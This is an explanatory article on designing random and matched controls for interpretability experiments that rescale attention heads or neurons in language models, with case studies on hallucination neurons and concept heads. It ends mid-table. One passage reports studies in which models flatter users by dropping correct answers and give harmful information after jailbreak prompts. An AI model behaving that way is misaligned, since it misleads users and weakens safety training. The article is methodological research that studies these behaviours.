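# Random-component and matched-magnitude controls for testing whether rescaling an attention head or neuron has a specific effect

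## What a rescaling edit does and what a control must rule out

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by how its internal parts work. In one standard experiment, a researcher multiplies the output of a few parts of a language model by some factor while the model runs, and checks whether a behaviour changes, such as how often the model flatters its user or gets facts wrong. A change is some evidence that those parts help to produce the behaviour. Controls help show how strong that evidence is by testing whether changing other parts, or disturbing the model equally hard in some other way, has the same effect. The design of a good control depends on what the multiplication does inside the model.

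### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer in turn computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns that sum into probabilities for the next token.

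Attention heads move information between token positions. GPT-2 small has twelve per layer, and large models have many more. Each head assigns a weight to each earlier token and takes a weighted average of information from those positions, producing a short vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). A matrix of learned weights, the output projection, then converts this vector into one as long as the residual stream. Most code concatenates the short vectors of all the heads and multiplies the result by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's vector by its own block of the matrix and adding up the results, so each head makes a separate contribution to the residual stream.

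The other half, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed vector of weights by it. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors. Heads and neurons therefore both contribute one vector per token to a sum, so "component" can refer to either.

### Multiplying an output by α

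Write c for the vector that a component adds at some token. A rescaling edit multiplies the component's output by a factor α, so the residual stream receives αc in place of c. The difference is

αc − c = (α − 1)c.

Multiplying a component's output c by α is equivalent to leaving the component alone and adding (α − 1)c to the residual stream. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reach the same expression for feed-forward neurons in *H-Neurons*, a study of neurons that predict false answers.

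Setting α = 1 changes nothing. Setting α = 0 adds −c, which removes the component; researchers call this rescaling edit zero ablation. Setting α = 2 adds another c, and setting α = −1 adds −2c, which reverses the component's contribution. Removing a component and doubling it are therefore changes of the same size in opposite directions. If both harm a behaviour about equally, a researcher should at least suspect that the size of the change matters more than its direction.

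Rescaling two components by the same factor α can change the residual stream by different amounts, because their outputs c can differ in size. Suppose head A adds a vector of length 10 at some token and head B adds one of length 0.5. Doubling each head changes the stream by those same lengths, so B would need α = 21 to match the size of the change from doubling A. If doubling A changes the behaviour and doubling B doesn't, the reason may be that A's change was larger, even if A has no special role.

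A neuron's activation is a poor guide to this length. Gao and colleagues point out that a neuron with a high activation can still hardly affect the layer's output if its weight vector is short. They measure a neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the whole feed-forward output, and show that this share grows almost in proportion to α. The derivation assumes that the rescaled component is a tiny part of its layer, which is reasonable for one neuron but less clearly so for a group tripled together. Even when the contribution grows in proportion to α, the change in behaviour may not, because the later layers are nonlinear.

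The vector c varies across tokens and prompts. When the edited components are in several layers, the early edits change the inputs to the later components, so α multiplies an output that has already shifted. Some models, including Google's Gemma 2 and 3, normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, so the simple sum holds only up to that step. The formula therefore gives the immediate change from an edit, but not its effect on the model's final output.

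A rescaling edit can only strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model already computes. It can't pick a new direction for a component's output, and this limit is much of its appeal as evidence. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) compares rescaling with steering vectors, which are whole vectors that a researcher adds to the residual stream. For a 19-token prompt in the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL, one factor per layer and position comes to 912 adjustable numbers, while one steering vector per layer and position comes to 1,459,200.

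The edit also has to act at the right place in the code. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes existing research code that mistakenly zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output. The output projection has already mixed the heads by then, so the slice contains only part of each head's contribution. Huang measured the effect of "removing" each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way and again correctly, by zeroing the head's short vector before the projection. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and no head ranked among the five most important under both methods.

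Even a correct zero ablation puts the model into a state that did not occur in training. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the usual alternative, mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. This reduces the risk of unusual activations, but it is not a rescaling edit because it adds the average minus c, which generally points in a different direction from c.

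### Four rival explanations

Suppose a researcher identifies some heads or neurons (the selected set) as responsible for a behaviour, rescales them, and sees the behaviour change. There are at least four possible explanations for the change besides the researcher's hypothesis, and each requires its own control.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Any few components would do it | Count-matched: the same edit on an equal number of randomly drawn components |
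| Any few components in those layers would do it | Layer-matched: a random set with the same number of components in each layer and none of the selected ones |
| Any push of that size would do it | Norm-matched: a comparison edit equal to the selected one in the length of a stated vector or matrix |
| The edit damages the model generally | Off-target task: a measurement on something the edit should leave alone |

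The count-matched control is a weak test because removing a few random heads will often do very little. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which researchers could remove most of a model's heads without catastrophic loss, because heads duplicate one another's work. This redundancy also makes null results hard to interpret. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may change nothing, though removing both would.

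Layers differ in how much their components matter, and selected components tend to be concentrated in a few layers. In Huang's experiment, the average random head lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.029 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm), while the average head from the same layers as the selected heads lowered it by 0.051. This difference comes from the layers, but a control matched only on the number of heads would have left it in the apparent effect of the selected heads.

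To build a layer-matched control, a researcher counts the selected heads in each layer and draws the same number of other heads from that layer. This may be impossible when the selected set is large. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which steps matter in a model's written reasoning, used this design when removing 128, 256 and 512 heads. At 512, the selected heads made up more than half of some late layers, so too few others remained for the control. The study made up the shortfall with the selected heads that had scored lowest on its selection measure. If 60% of a layer's heads are selected, for example, only 40% remain for a control that needs 60%, so 20% of the layer's heads must belong to both sets.

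A head's contribution is its short activation vector multiplied by its block of the output projection, so control heads can be matched on the size of either one, and the choice can change the result. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of heads in the model Gemma 4 31B, tried both. Removing one particular head did 2.8 times as much harm as removing control heads with a similar activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector. The ratio fell to 1.2 when the controls instead had a similar output-projection norm, which is the overall size of the weight matrix. A "norm-matched" comparison is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which norm was matched.

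Matching of this kind matters most when the selection method favours large components. Ranking heads by how strongly their outputs differ between two conditions tends to pick heads with large output matrices, so *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compared such heads with random heads of equal output-weight norm. A researcher can also choose random heads without matching their norms and adjust each one's α until (α − 1)c has the required length, or add a random vector of that length instead of rescaling a head.

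Comparisons with random sets matched for number, layers and size do not rule out general damage. A set could have a larger effect than every matched random set because it happens to contain heads that every task depends on. An off-target task is needed to check for this. The specificity contrast is the edit's effect on the target task minus its effect on the off-target task. It must also be computed for the random sets, because if the target task is easier to disrupt than the off-target one, any edit will give a positive contrast.

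The score on the off-target task must also be able to fall. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no edit could have lowered its accuracy, and the lack of a drop could have been mistaken for perfect specificity. Huang instead scored the log-probability of the correct answer, which can keep falling when accuracy is already zero. Stoehr and colleagues check for collateral change on the same prompt, without a second task, by measuring how far the edit shifts the model's whole next-token distribution and penalising shifts beyond the two answers of interest.

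A more aggressive check is to damage the model on purpose and see whether the measure scores general harm as a specific effect. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied models that take both images and text, and blocked heads from attending to the picture instead of rescaling them. They applied the same block to whole layers, random sets of 200 or 400 heads, and other sets likely to cause general harm. These scored at most 0.025 on their measure of how much the model needs a set of heads to recognise a picture, compared with 0.125 for the selected set.

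### Choosing on some examples and testing on others

Selected sets usually come from a ranking. The researcher measures every head's effect on some examples and keeps the top five. If the test reuses those examples and its statistic is the average of the five heads' separate effects, the selected set is guaranteed to score higher than any random set of five other heads. The five highest of 144 measurements have a higher average than any other five, even if the measured effects are pure noise.

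Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues used all their brain-scan data to choose the points that responded to the experimental conditions, and only then split the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier could tell which kind of object people were looking at, and which judgement they were making about it, with more than 90% accuracy. The same analysis gave equivalent results on randomly generated numbers. When they chose the points on separate data, accuracy on the random numbers dropped to the chance level of 50%. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the judgement and to about 75% for the kind of object, so double dipping had produced the first result and inflated the second, which was real. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, Kriegeskorte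 and colleagues counted 57 with at least one analysis of this type.

The remedy is to test on held-out data, meaning examples not used to choose the set. Huang split 200 copying examples in half before computing any effect, ranked the heads on one half and tested the top five on the other. This deals with noise in the sample, but both halves come from the same template, so a head that matters only for that template will still pass.

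A researcher who tries ten values of the scaling factor α and reports the one that works best for the selected set should also report the best of the ten for each random set, so that the selected set doesn't get more chances to show an effect.

### Ranking the selected set among random draws

With the set fixed and held-out data in hand, the researcher draws a random set, applies the same edit, records the effect, and repeats. Many draws give a control distribution, and the selected set's place in it gives a rank p-value:

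p = (k + 1)/(B + 1),

where B is the number of draws and k the number that do at least as well as the selected set.

The ones are added because the selected set is counted along with the B random draws. If the selected set is no different from a random draw, it is equally likely to take any position in a ranking of all B + 1 sets. The chance that it ranks first is 1/(B + 1), and the chance that it ranks in the top k + 1 is (k + 1)/(B + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains this for geneticists, whose software often reported k/B instead, which can be exactly zero. With 1,000 draws for each of 30,000 genes and no real effects, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero, and correcting for multiple tests would leave those zeros unchanged.

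The number of random draws limits how small the p-value can be. None of Huang's 1,000 random sets matched the selected five, which gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With one draw it is 1/2, because one random set would beat another half the time. Kadir and Sonntag describe two 2026 papers on visual heads that each relied on a single random draw. Random draws can also differ greatly from one another, so a single draw represents the rest poorly.

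Testing several sets at once requires more random draws. Kadir and Sonntag tested twelve sets and used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which the correction raises to 0.57, so no result could have been significant. For the two most promising sets they made 250 draws, which lowered the smallest possible p-value to 0.004, and the corrected value was 0.048.

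The p-value depends on the pool from which the control sets are drawn. Layer-matched pools leave out the selected components, so one very strong head can give a whole set a low p-value. Suppose only one head in a layer of twelve matters, and somebody picks a "selected" set of three at random. The set has a one in four chance of containing the strong head. If it does, no control set can contain that head, so every control has a smaller effect and the p-value takes its lowest possible value even though the selection was random. An exact p-value would need a pool that includes the selected heads. With the exclusion in place, a low p-value still means that the set has a larger effect than the other heads in its layers, but the researcher should examine its members individually before attributing the effect to the set as a whole.

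A low rank p-value also doesn't show how large an effect is. If rescaling random sets has almost no effect, a set with a slightly larger effect will still rank above all of them.

### Beating random, being confined, being unique

Three claims tend to appear together in this literature: that the edit has more effect than the same edit on random components, that its effect is confined to the target behaviour, and, most strongly, that no other set of components would produce that effect. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Huang makes a related distinction with a ladder of causal claims. An effect that replicates and exceeds matched controls is one rung below a specific causal contribution and two rungs below an account of what the heads compute.

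Random draws settle whether rescaling the chosen set has a larger effect than rescaling a random one, if there are enough draws and they are sensibly matched. Off-target tasks help test whether the effect is confined to the target task, but only against the tasks the researcher chose. Rescaling a head might leave arithmetic intact and still affect translation. It is much harder to show that no other set would produce the same effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not by itself show that editing that component was necessary, or that it was the best place to edit.

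Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where the first claim held and the third failed. They followed an earlier method for making a model more truthful, which picks 16 of its 1,024 heads and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. The selected heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). But when Wang and Veitch replaced the fixed vectors with edits optimised for each set of heads, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and both came close to fine-tuning across all the heads. They then tested 24 heads one at a time and found five for which editing that head was enough on its own.

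How far this result applies to rescaling is debatable. An optimised edit can make a head output something it never normally would, so the result shows that one can control truthfulness from many heads, but not that doubling those heads' outputs would have any effect. A rescaling edit also has no vector to optimise. However, the original comparison was uneven in a way that is easy to repeat. The fixed vectors came from the same activation statistics used to choose the heads, so the random heads may have received noisier vectors, as Wang and Veitch suggest. If so, the tiny p-value partly reflected how well the edit suited each set of heads.

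Random draws are also likely to miss neurons that could play the same role as the selected ones. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, studied small sets of neurons that predict false answers in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set, and those outside neurons may play the same role. A random draw of nine neurons is very unlikely to include any particular one of them, so a selected set can outperform every random set even though close substitutes were not tested. Cavus and colleagues propose drawing the control neurons from these correlated neurons instead, but leave that comparison for future work.

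## Hallucination neurons: one claim and two retests with random neurons

Researchers have long argued that a model stores something in particular neurons by scaling those neurons and comparing the effect with that of scaling others. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used this method to look for neurons that store individual facts in BERT, an early transformer. Setting the chosen neurons to zero (α = 0) lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them (α = 2) raised it. The same edits to baseline neurons, picked for high activation, had much smaller effects. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, found that the method also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and a noun. They argued that the edits change which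 words the model produces but don't show where it stores knowledge. Scaling neurons can therefore have a larger effect than scaling controls even if the neurons don't do what their name suggests, and the same could be true of hallucination neurons.

### The original claim

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. Gao and colleagues reported in December 2025 that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons are enough to predict when this will happen. They also argued that these neurons cause over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the prompt even when that means giving a false or unsafe answer. On this view, a model that makes up an answer is complying with a request for one.

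To find the neurons, they put questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, to each model ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. For every neuron they computed its average share of its layer's output, once over the words that state the answer and once over the rest of the response. A classifier then learned to tell the answer words of false responses from everything else. It gives each neuron j a weight θⱼ, and training minimises

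prediction error + λ Σ|θⱼ|.

The second term, an L1 penalty, discourages the use of many neurons and drives most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights form the selected set, and a larger λ generally gives a smaller set.

Gao and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and kept the one that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. They sensibly wanted to leave out neurons that the model needs for everything, but this method meant that they chose the set partly by the effect of a rescaling edit. If suppressing these neurons leaves TriviaQA performance intact, that is partly because they were selected for this property. Random control sets would need to be selected for it too. The compliance scores were not used in the selection, so this problem affects them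 less.

For the main experiment, they multiplied the selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, and measured compliance on four benchmarks. A model counts as compliant if it:

- answers a question with a false premise without correcting the premise (FalseQA);
- goes along with a fabricated passage against what it knows (FaithEval);
- drops a correct answer for an incorrect one after the user expresses doubt (a sycophancy test);
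- gives harmful information in reply to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

Compliance rose with α, at an average slope of about 3.03 in the smaller models and 2.40 in the larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, raising α from 0 to 3 adds about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger ones.

Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for the classifier, but their account of the scaling experiments doesn't describe editing random neurons. This is a serious gap, because general damage to a model could make it look more compliant on several of these benchmarks. If the model can no longer detect a false premise, it can't correct it. If its answers become less stable, it will change more correct answers to incorrect ones when asked again. Damage could also weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

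Damage is a poor explanation if compliance falls when the neurons are removed (α = 0) and rises when their activations are doubled (α = 2), because these are opposite changes. But an average slope can't show that both happen. The range from 0 to 3 extends twice as far above α = 1 as below it, so amplification alone could produce much of the slope. Even if compliance does move in opposite directions, random neurons could produce the same pattern, since some of them will happen to push towards compliance.

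### April 2026: no effect to explain

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) selected neurons separately in six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code) and scaled them by factors of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3 in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They added the missing control by applying the same factors to neurons drawn uniformly at random.

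Removing the selected neurons raised the share of wrong answers in their own domain by only 0.0019 (p = 0.316). With 200 held-out questions per domain and model, that is about seven extra wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling the neurons lowered the share by only 0.0006. Rescaling random neurons had about zero effect at every factor, but because the selected neurons had no effect either, this control could not show whether an effect was specific to them.

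This is good evidence that the selected neurons don't control how often the model is wrong. It is much weaker evidence against Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance. Vaddi and Vaddi point out this difference and suggest that the neurons' causal role may depend on the behaviour. Compliance can also have little effect on several of their tasks. In one, the model labels the sentiment of financial news, and in another it judges whether a piece of code has a vulnerability. A wrong label counts as a hallucination, but it is hard to see how a less compliant model would avoid it.

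Vaddi and Vaddi also selected neurons differently. They labelled each question by the model's answer to it, without requiring ten consistent answers, and did not measure a neuron's contribution as a share of the layer's output, so they may have found a somewhat different kind of neuron.

Their tests of the classifiers bear more directly on whether a single tendency causes false answers. They scored each classifier by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers averaged 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgement, so it tended to rank right answers as more likely to be wrong. This poor transfer is evidence against one disposition to comply causing every kind of false answer. A shared cause remains possible,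 because the tasks also differ in format and a classifier can fail to transfer when the same neurons need different weights.

### September 2026: random neurons come close

The second retest did find an effect. Cavus and colleagues used TriviaQA to select nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B, about 0.003% of the model's total. They used biomedical questions from BioASQ to select seven neurons in MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the model. They then measured accuracy on 500 held-out questions with five random seeds.

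| Edit | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons, α = 0 | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Selected neurons, α = 2 | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| "Random baseline" | 0.482 | 0.504 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce. The supporting p-values (below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma) come from McNemar's test, which uses the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong. But the test compares suppressing the selected neurons with making no edit, so it shows that suppression has an effect without testing whether suppressing nine other neurons would have the same one.

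That comparison depends on the random figures, and it is not quite certain what they measure. The protocol calls for a layer-matched control, so they are most naturally read as the model's accuracy after suppressing random neurons. However, the documentation of hprobes, Cavus's software for finding these neurons, lists a random-neuron baseline under the step that scores the classifier, and its *How It Works* describes the scaling step without mentioning random neurons. A classifier that learned nothing from random neurons would score about 0.5, which is close to both 0.482 and 0.504. The model's accuracy is also close to 0.5, so the numbers fit either reading. The documentation is older than the paper and may not match the experiment. But if the random figures describe a classifier, the retest has no random control for the edit.

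On the natural reading, suppressing the selected neurons in Gemma lowers the score by 0.024, and suppressing random ones lowers it by 0.014, or 58% as much. The difference of 0.010 is five questions in 500. Cavus and colleagues give no margin of error for the random figure and don't test the difference, so it could easily be noise. Even if each of the five seeds used a fresh random set, and suppressing the selected neurons lowered the score more than suppressing any of those sets, the rank p-value would be 1/6, or 0.17.

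In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowers accuracy by 0.009, while suppressing seven random neurons raises it by 0.018. The random neurons didn't reproduce the drop, but since they can shift accuracy twice as far, a shift of 0.009 is not much evidence that the selected neurons are special.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did test the difference between selected and random neurons, using medical questions and steering neurons in one layer of each of four models. Steering is not rescaling as defined here, since a strength of zero leaves the model unchanged, but the comparison has the same form. Steering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on the paper's measure, and steering random ones shifted it by 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, narrowly included zero. After correction for multiple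 tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for steering the selected neurons, although some had too few false answers to detect one.

### Does lower accuracy support over-compliance?

If the nine neurons in Gemma cause hallucinations, the simplest prediction is that removing them would raise accuracy. Cavus and colleagues instead interpret a drop in accuracy as confirming that the neurons have causal control. The drop would go against this prediction even if it is larger than the drop from removing random neurons.

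Reduced over-compliance could indirectly explain a fall in accuracy. A less compliant model would answer "I don't know" more often, and the scoring counts a refusal as an incorrect answer. These extra refusals lower accuracy only on questions that the model would otherwise have got right, perhaps by a lucky guess. But a fall in accuracy is equally compatible with a slightly broken model.

Counting refusals and false answers separately would help distinguish these possibilities. If the neurons drive over-compliance, suppressing them should produce more refusals and fewer false answers, whereas damage to the model would tend to add false answers. Cavus and colleagues report only the combined accuracy.

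Their results for doubling the neurons fit damage to the model a little better than increased compliance. A more compliant model should guess where it would otherwise have declined, and some guesses will be right, so accuracy should hold steady or rise. Instead, it fell by 0.006 in Gemma and by 0.019 in MedGemma. These drops are small, and the significance tests cover only suppression, but either suppressing or doubling the neurons lowered accuracy in both models.

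Cavus and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't measure general ability after the edit, so they can't rule out broad degradation. That risk is somewhat higher than in the original study because they fixed the L1 penalty's strength in advance, whereas Gao and colleagues tuned it partly to exclude neurons needed for other tasks. Repeating the four compliance benchmarks with layer-matched random neurons and adding an off-target task would test the original claim far more directly than either retest.

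### Neurons with close substitutes

The more persuasive part of the September retest is about how the classifier chooses its neurons. Cavus and colleagues propose five checks as a minimum standard for claims that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour. In the table below, the overlap between two sets is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Check | Warning sign | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
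|---|---|---|
| Correlation of selected neurons with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 |
| Overlap between sets selected from resampled data | Average below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 across three datasets |
| Share of selected neurons that still rank at the top under a different penalty | Below 50% | 0 to 25% |
| Same edit on random neurons from the same layers | Similar effect | 0.482, against 0.472 for the selected set |
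| Overlap between sets selected on different datasets or models | Near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets |

The warning thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues say, but the reason for the first three checks is solid. Suppose two neurons always contribute equally, and the classifier needs them to have a combined weight of 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give equally good predictions and the same L1 penalty, λ, so the penalty doesn't favour either neuron. When two neurons are nearly but not exactly alike, small chance variations in the data decide which one keeps a nonzero weight. The third check uses an L2 penalty, λ Σθⱼ², which is λ for (1, 0) but only λ/2 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight across both. If the two penalties favour different neurons, the L1 classifier has probably picked representatives from larger groups of similar neurons.

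The other studies support the same conclusion. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their classifiers with different random seeds, the selected sets of neurons had an average overlap of 0.467. Vankadaru and colleagues found that choosing neurons carefully helped detection mainly for sets of fewer than about 50. They reached an AUROC of 0.807 with 500 random neurons from one layer of BioMistral-7B, a medical model, compared with 0.808 for their best classifier on that layer.

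The selection isn't arbitrary, however, because the sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons in Gemma, and two random sets of that size would almost never share even one. One of the four, in layer 16, also appears in the MedGemma set. The figure of 19 out of 22 has no control, because Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have a close correlate. If nearly all do, correlation is a general feature of the model and the check would flag almost any selected set, though the problem of substitutes would remain.

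Cavus and colleagues did not run the correlated-neuron control, and its result is hard to guess. The correlation is between the sizes of two neurons' contributions across examples, so correlated neurons tend to be active together, but the vectors they add to the residual stream can still point in quite different directions. Two neurons could be interchangeable for predicting a hallucination and still have opposite effects on the answer.

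If scaling the correlated neurons changed behaviour as much as scaling the selected ones, the claim would have to be about the group. If it had no effect, the selected neurons would have passed a much harder test than a comparison with random neurons. A further experiment could scale whole groups together to avoid the redundancy that may also explain the null result in April. It would need random groups as large as the real ones, because removing more neurons tends to do more damage, whichever neurons they are.

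### Neurons for fake citations

In a related study, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these problems. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to write academic references from memory and looked for neurons that predict an error in each field: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Their classifier combines L1 and L2 penalties, which makes it less likely to pick one neuron arbitrarily from a correlated group. They repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples and kept only the neurons it chose in more than 60% of them. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field.

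Removing the neurons selected for a field raised accuracy on that field by 6.5 percentage points for titles, 6.2 for authors and 0.6 for DOIs, but lowered it by 2.0 for years and 6.1 for venues. Removing random neurons instead lowered average accuracy over five trials on every field, by 2.2 to 16.4 points. An improvement is more informative than a fall because general damage is unlikely to make references more accurate. Comparing selected with random neurons across the five fields gave p = 0.062. With only five pairs, the lowest possible p-value was 1/32, or 0.031.

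These numbers are less reliable than they look. Each condition with selected neurons covers at most 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. It is also odd that removing a few random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered the score on titles by 16 points, when random neurons had no effect in the April retest. Chen and colleagues report one set of random averages for all five fields, although the selected sets differ in size by a factor of seven. Results for each trial, with random sets matched to each field's count and layers, would show whether one bad draw caused the fall.

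The random trials covered only removal, but the control seems most necessary for amplification. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%, but it also cut author accuracy from 17.5% to zero and DOI accuracy from 54.6% to 2.4%. The model seems unable to recall references at all after this change, and many other sets of 224 neurons might have the same effect at α = 4. By contrast, amplifying the DOI neurons by the same factor lowered DOI accuracy to 38.1% but raised accuracy on the other four fields.

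## Concept heads and cultural heads scaled against random heads from the same layers

In the retests of hallucination neurons, either the selected neurons had no effect or random neurons had nearly as large an effect. Attention heads have given clearer results. In two studies, editing a few selected heads changed a model's behaviour far more than making the same edit to random heads from the same layers. However, neither study tested the random heads at every scaling factor it used on the selected heads.

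### Heads that write colour words

In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that produce words of a particular kind, such as colours or country names. A language model's last step compares the residual stream with one vector per vocabulary token, and a closer match makes that token more probable. A head whose output points along the vectors for "red" and "blue" therefore directly makes those words more probable.

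To score a head for colours, Basile and colleagues collect its outputs on many inputs and try to rebuild them from the vectors for colour words alone. Their algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, works as follows:

1. Find the colour-word vector that correlates most strongly with the head's outputs across all the inputs.
2. Compute the combination of all the vectors chosen so far that comes closest to the outputs.
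3. Subtract this combination from the outputs and repeat on the remainder, typically for 50 rounds.

A head's score is the share of the variance in its outputs that the final combination explains. The 8, 16 or 32 heads with the highest scores form the selected set. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so even the largest set is about 3% of them.

For each selected set, Basile and colleagues drew ten layer-matched control sets and reported the median and interquartile range of their results. With ten draws, a rank p-value can't be lower than 1/11 (about 0.09), so the evidence has to come from the size of the gap between the selected set and the controls. Ten draws also give only a rough estimate of how much random sets vary.

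### Reversal and amplification

Basile and colleagues reversed the heads for toxic words (α = −1) in Mistral-7B and used a classifier to count toxic replies on two sets of provocative prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and TET. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that takes images and text, they tested both reversing heads and amplifying them (α = 5), and counted words for colours, sentiments and quantities in the captions. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which compares each caption with human-written captions of the same image. The table gives their results for 32 heads, scaled so that the unedited model scores 1. Values for the random sets are medians.

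| Measure | α | Selected heads | Random heads | Quality, selected | Quality, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies, RealToxicityPrompts | −1 | 0.66 | 1.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Toxic replies, TET | −1 | 0.49 | 0.95 | not reported | not reported |
| Colour words | −1 | 0.14 | 1.21 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Colour words | 5 | 2.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Sentiment words | −1 | 0.03 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
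| Sentiment words | 5 | 4.57 | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Quantity words | −1 | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Quantity words | 5 | 1.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The caption results are strong evidence that these heads affect the words in question. Reversing the heads removes most of the words and amplifying them adds more, which general damage would be unlikely to do. By contrast, accuracy fell whether Cavus and colleagues suppressed or doubled the hallucination neurons in Gemma and MedGemma. Basile and colleagues also scaled the random heads by both factors, so each result has its own control. Results were similar in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-13B.

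The toxicity results are weaker. Basile and colleagues did not amplify the toxic heads, so there is no opposite effect to check. They also report no measure of general text quality, which matters because an incoherent reply may count as less toxic. Disturbing random heads in the same layers does not usually make replies less toxic, but disturbing the selected heads may do more damage. In the captions, reversing the colour heads lowered the quality score by 20%, compared with 2% for random heads. As a second check, Basile and colleagues counted toxic words that they had not used to select the heads. With 32 heads, these words fell to 0.72 and 0.56 of their usual frequency on the two sets of prompts, but with 8 heads they did not fall on RealToxicityPrompts.

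Some of the effect is also built into the selection. The method picks heads whose outputs point towards colour words, and subtracting such an output makes those words less probable almost by definition, so random heads would be unlikely to do as well. Heads that a rival method picks for the same concept are a harder comparison. Basile and colleagues used heads picked with the logit lens, which reads a head's output by comparing it directly with the vocabulary vectors. In Mistral-7B, reversing the country-name heads that their own method selected lowered scores more on trivia questions with a country as the answer than on other questions. Reversing the logit-lens heads lowered both about equally, while reversing random heads had little effect on either. Heads can therefore have a much larger effect than layer-matched random heads without being specific to the concept.

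Basile and colleagues scaled the selected and random heads by the same factor α, so heads with larger outputs were changed more. The score they used to select heads is a share of variance, which doesn't directly favour large outputs, but the selected heads could still have them. A difference in output size can't explain why colour words become rarer at one value of α and more common at the other. It could explain part of the gap between selected and random heads, which is why other researchers match on norm.

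### Two models in which random heads had large effects

Basile and colleagues repeated the caption experiment in Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 8 heads, the selected sets again did better than the random ones, but some larger sets of random heads also had big effects. The next table gives medians for random heads only, again relative to the unedited model.

| Model and word type | Random heads | Words at α = −1 | Quality at α = −1 | Words at α = 5 | Quality at α = 5 |
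|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, colours | 32 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
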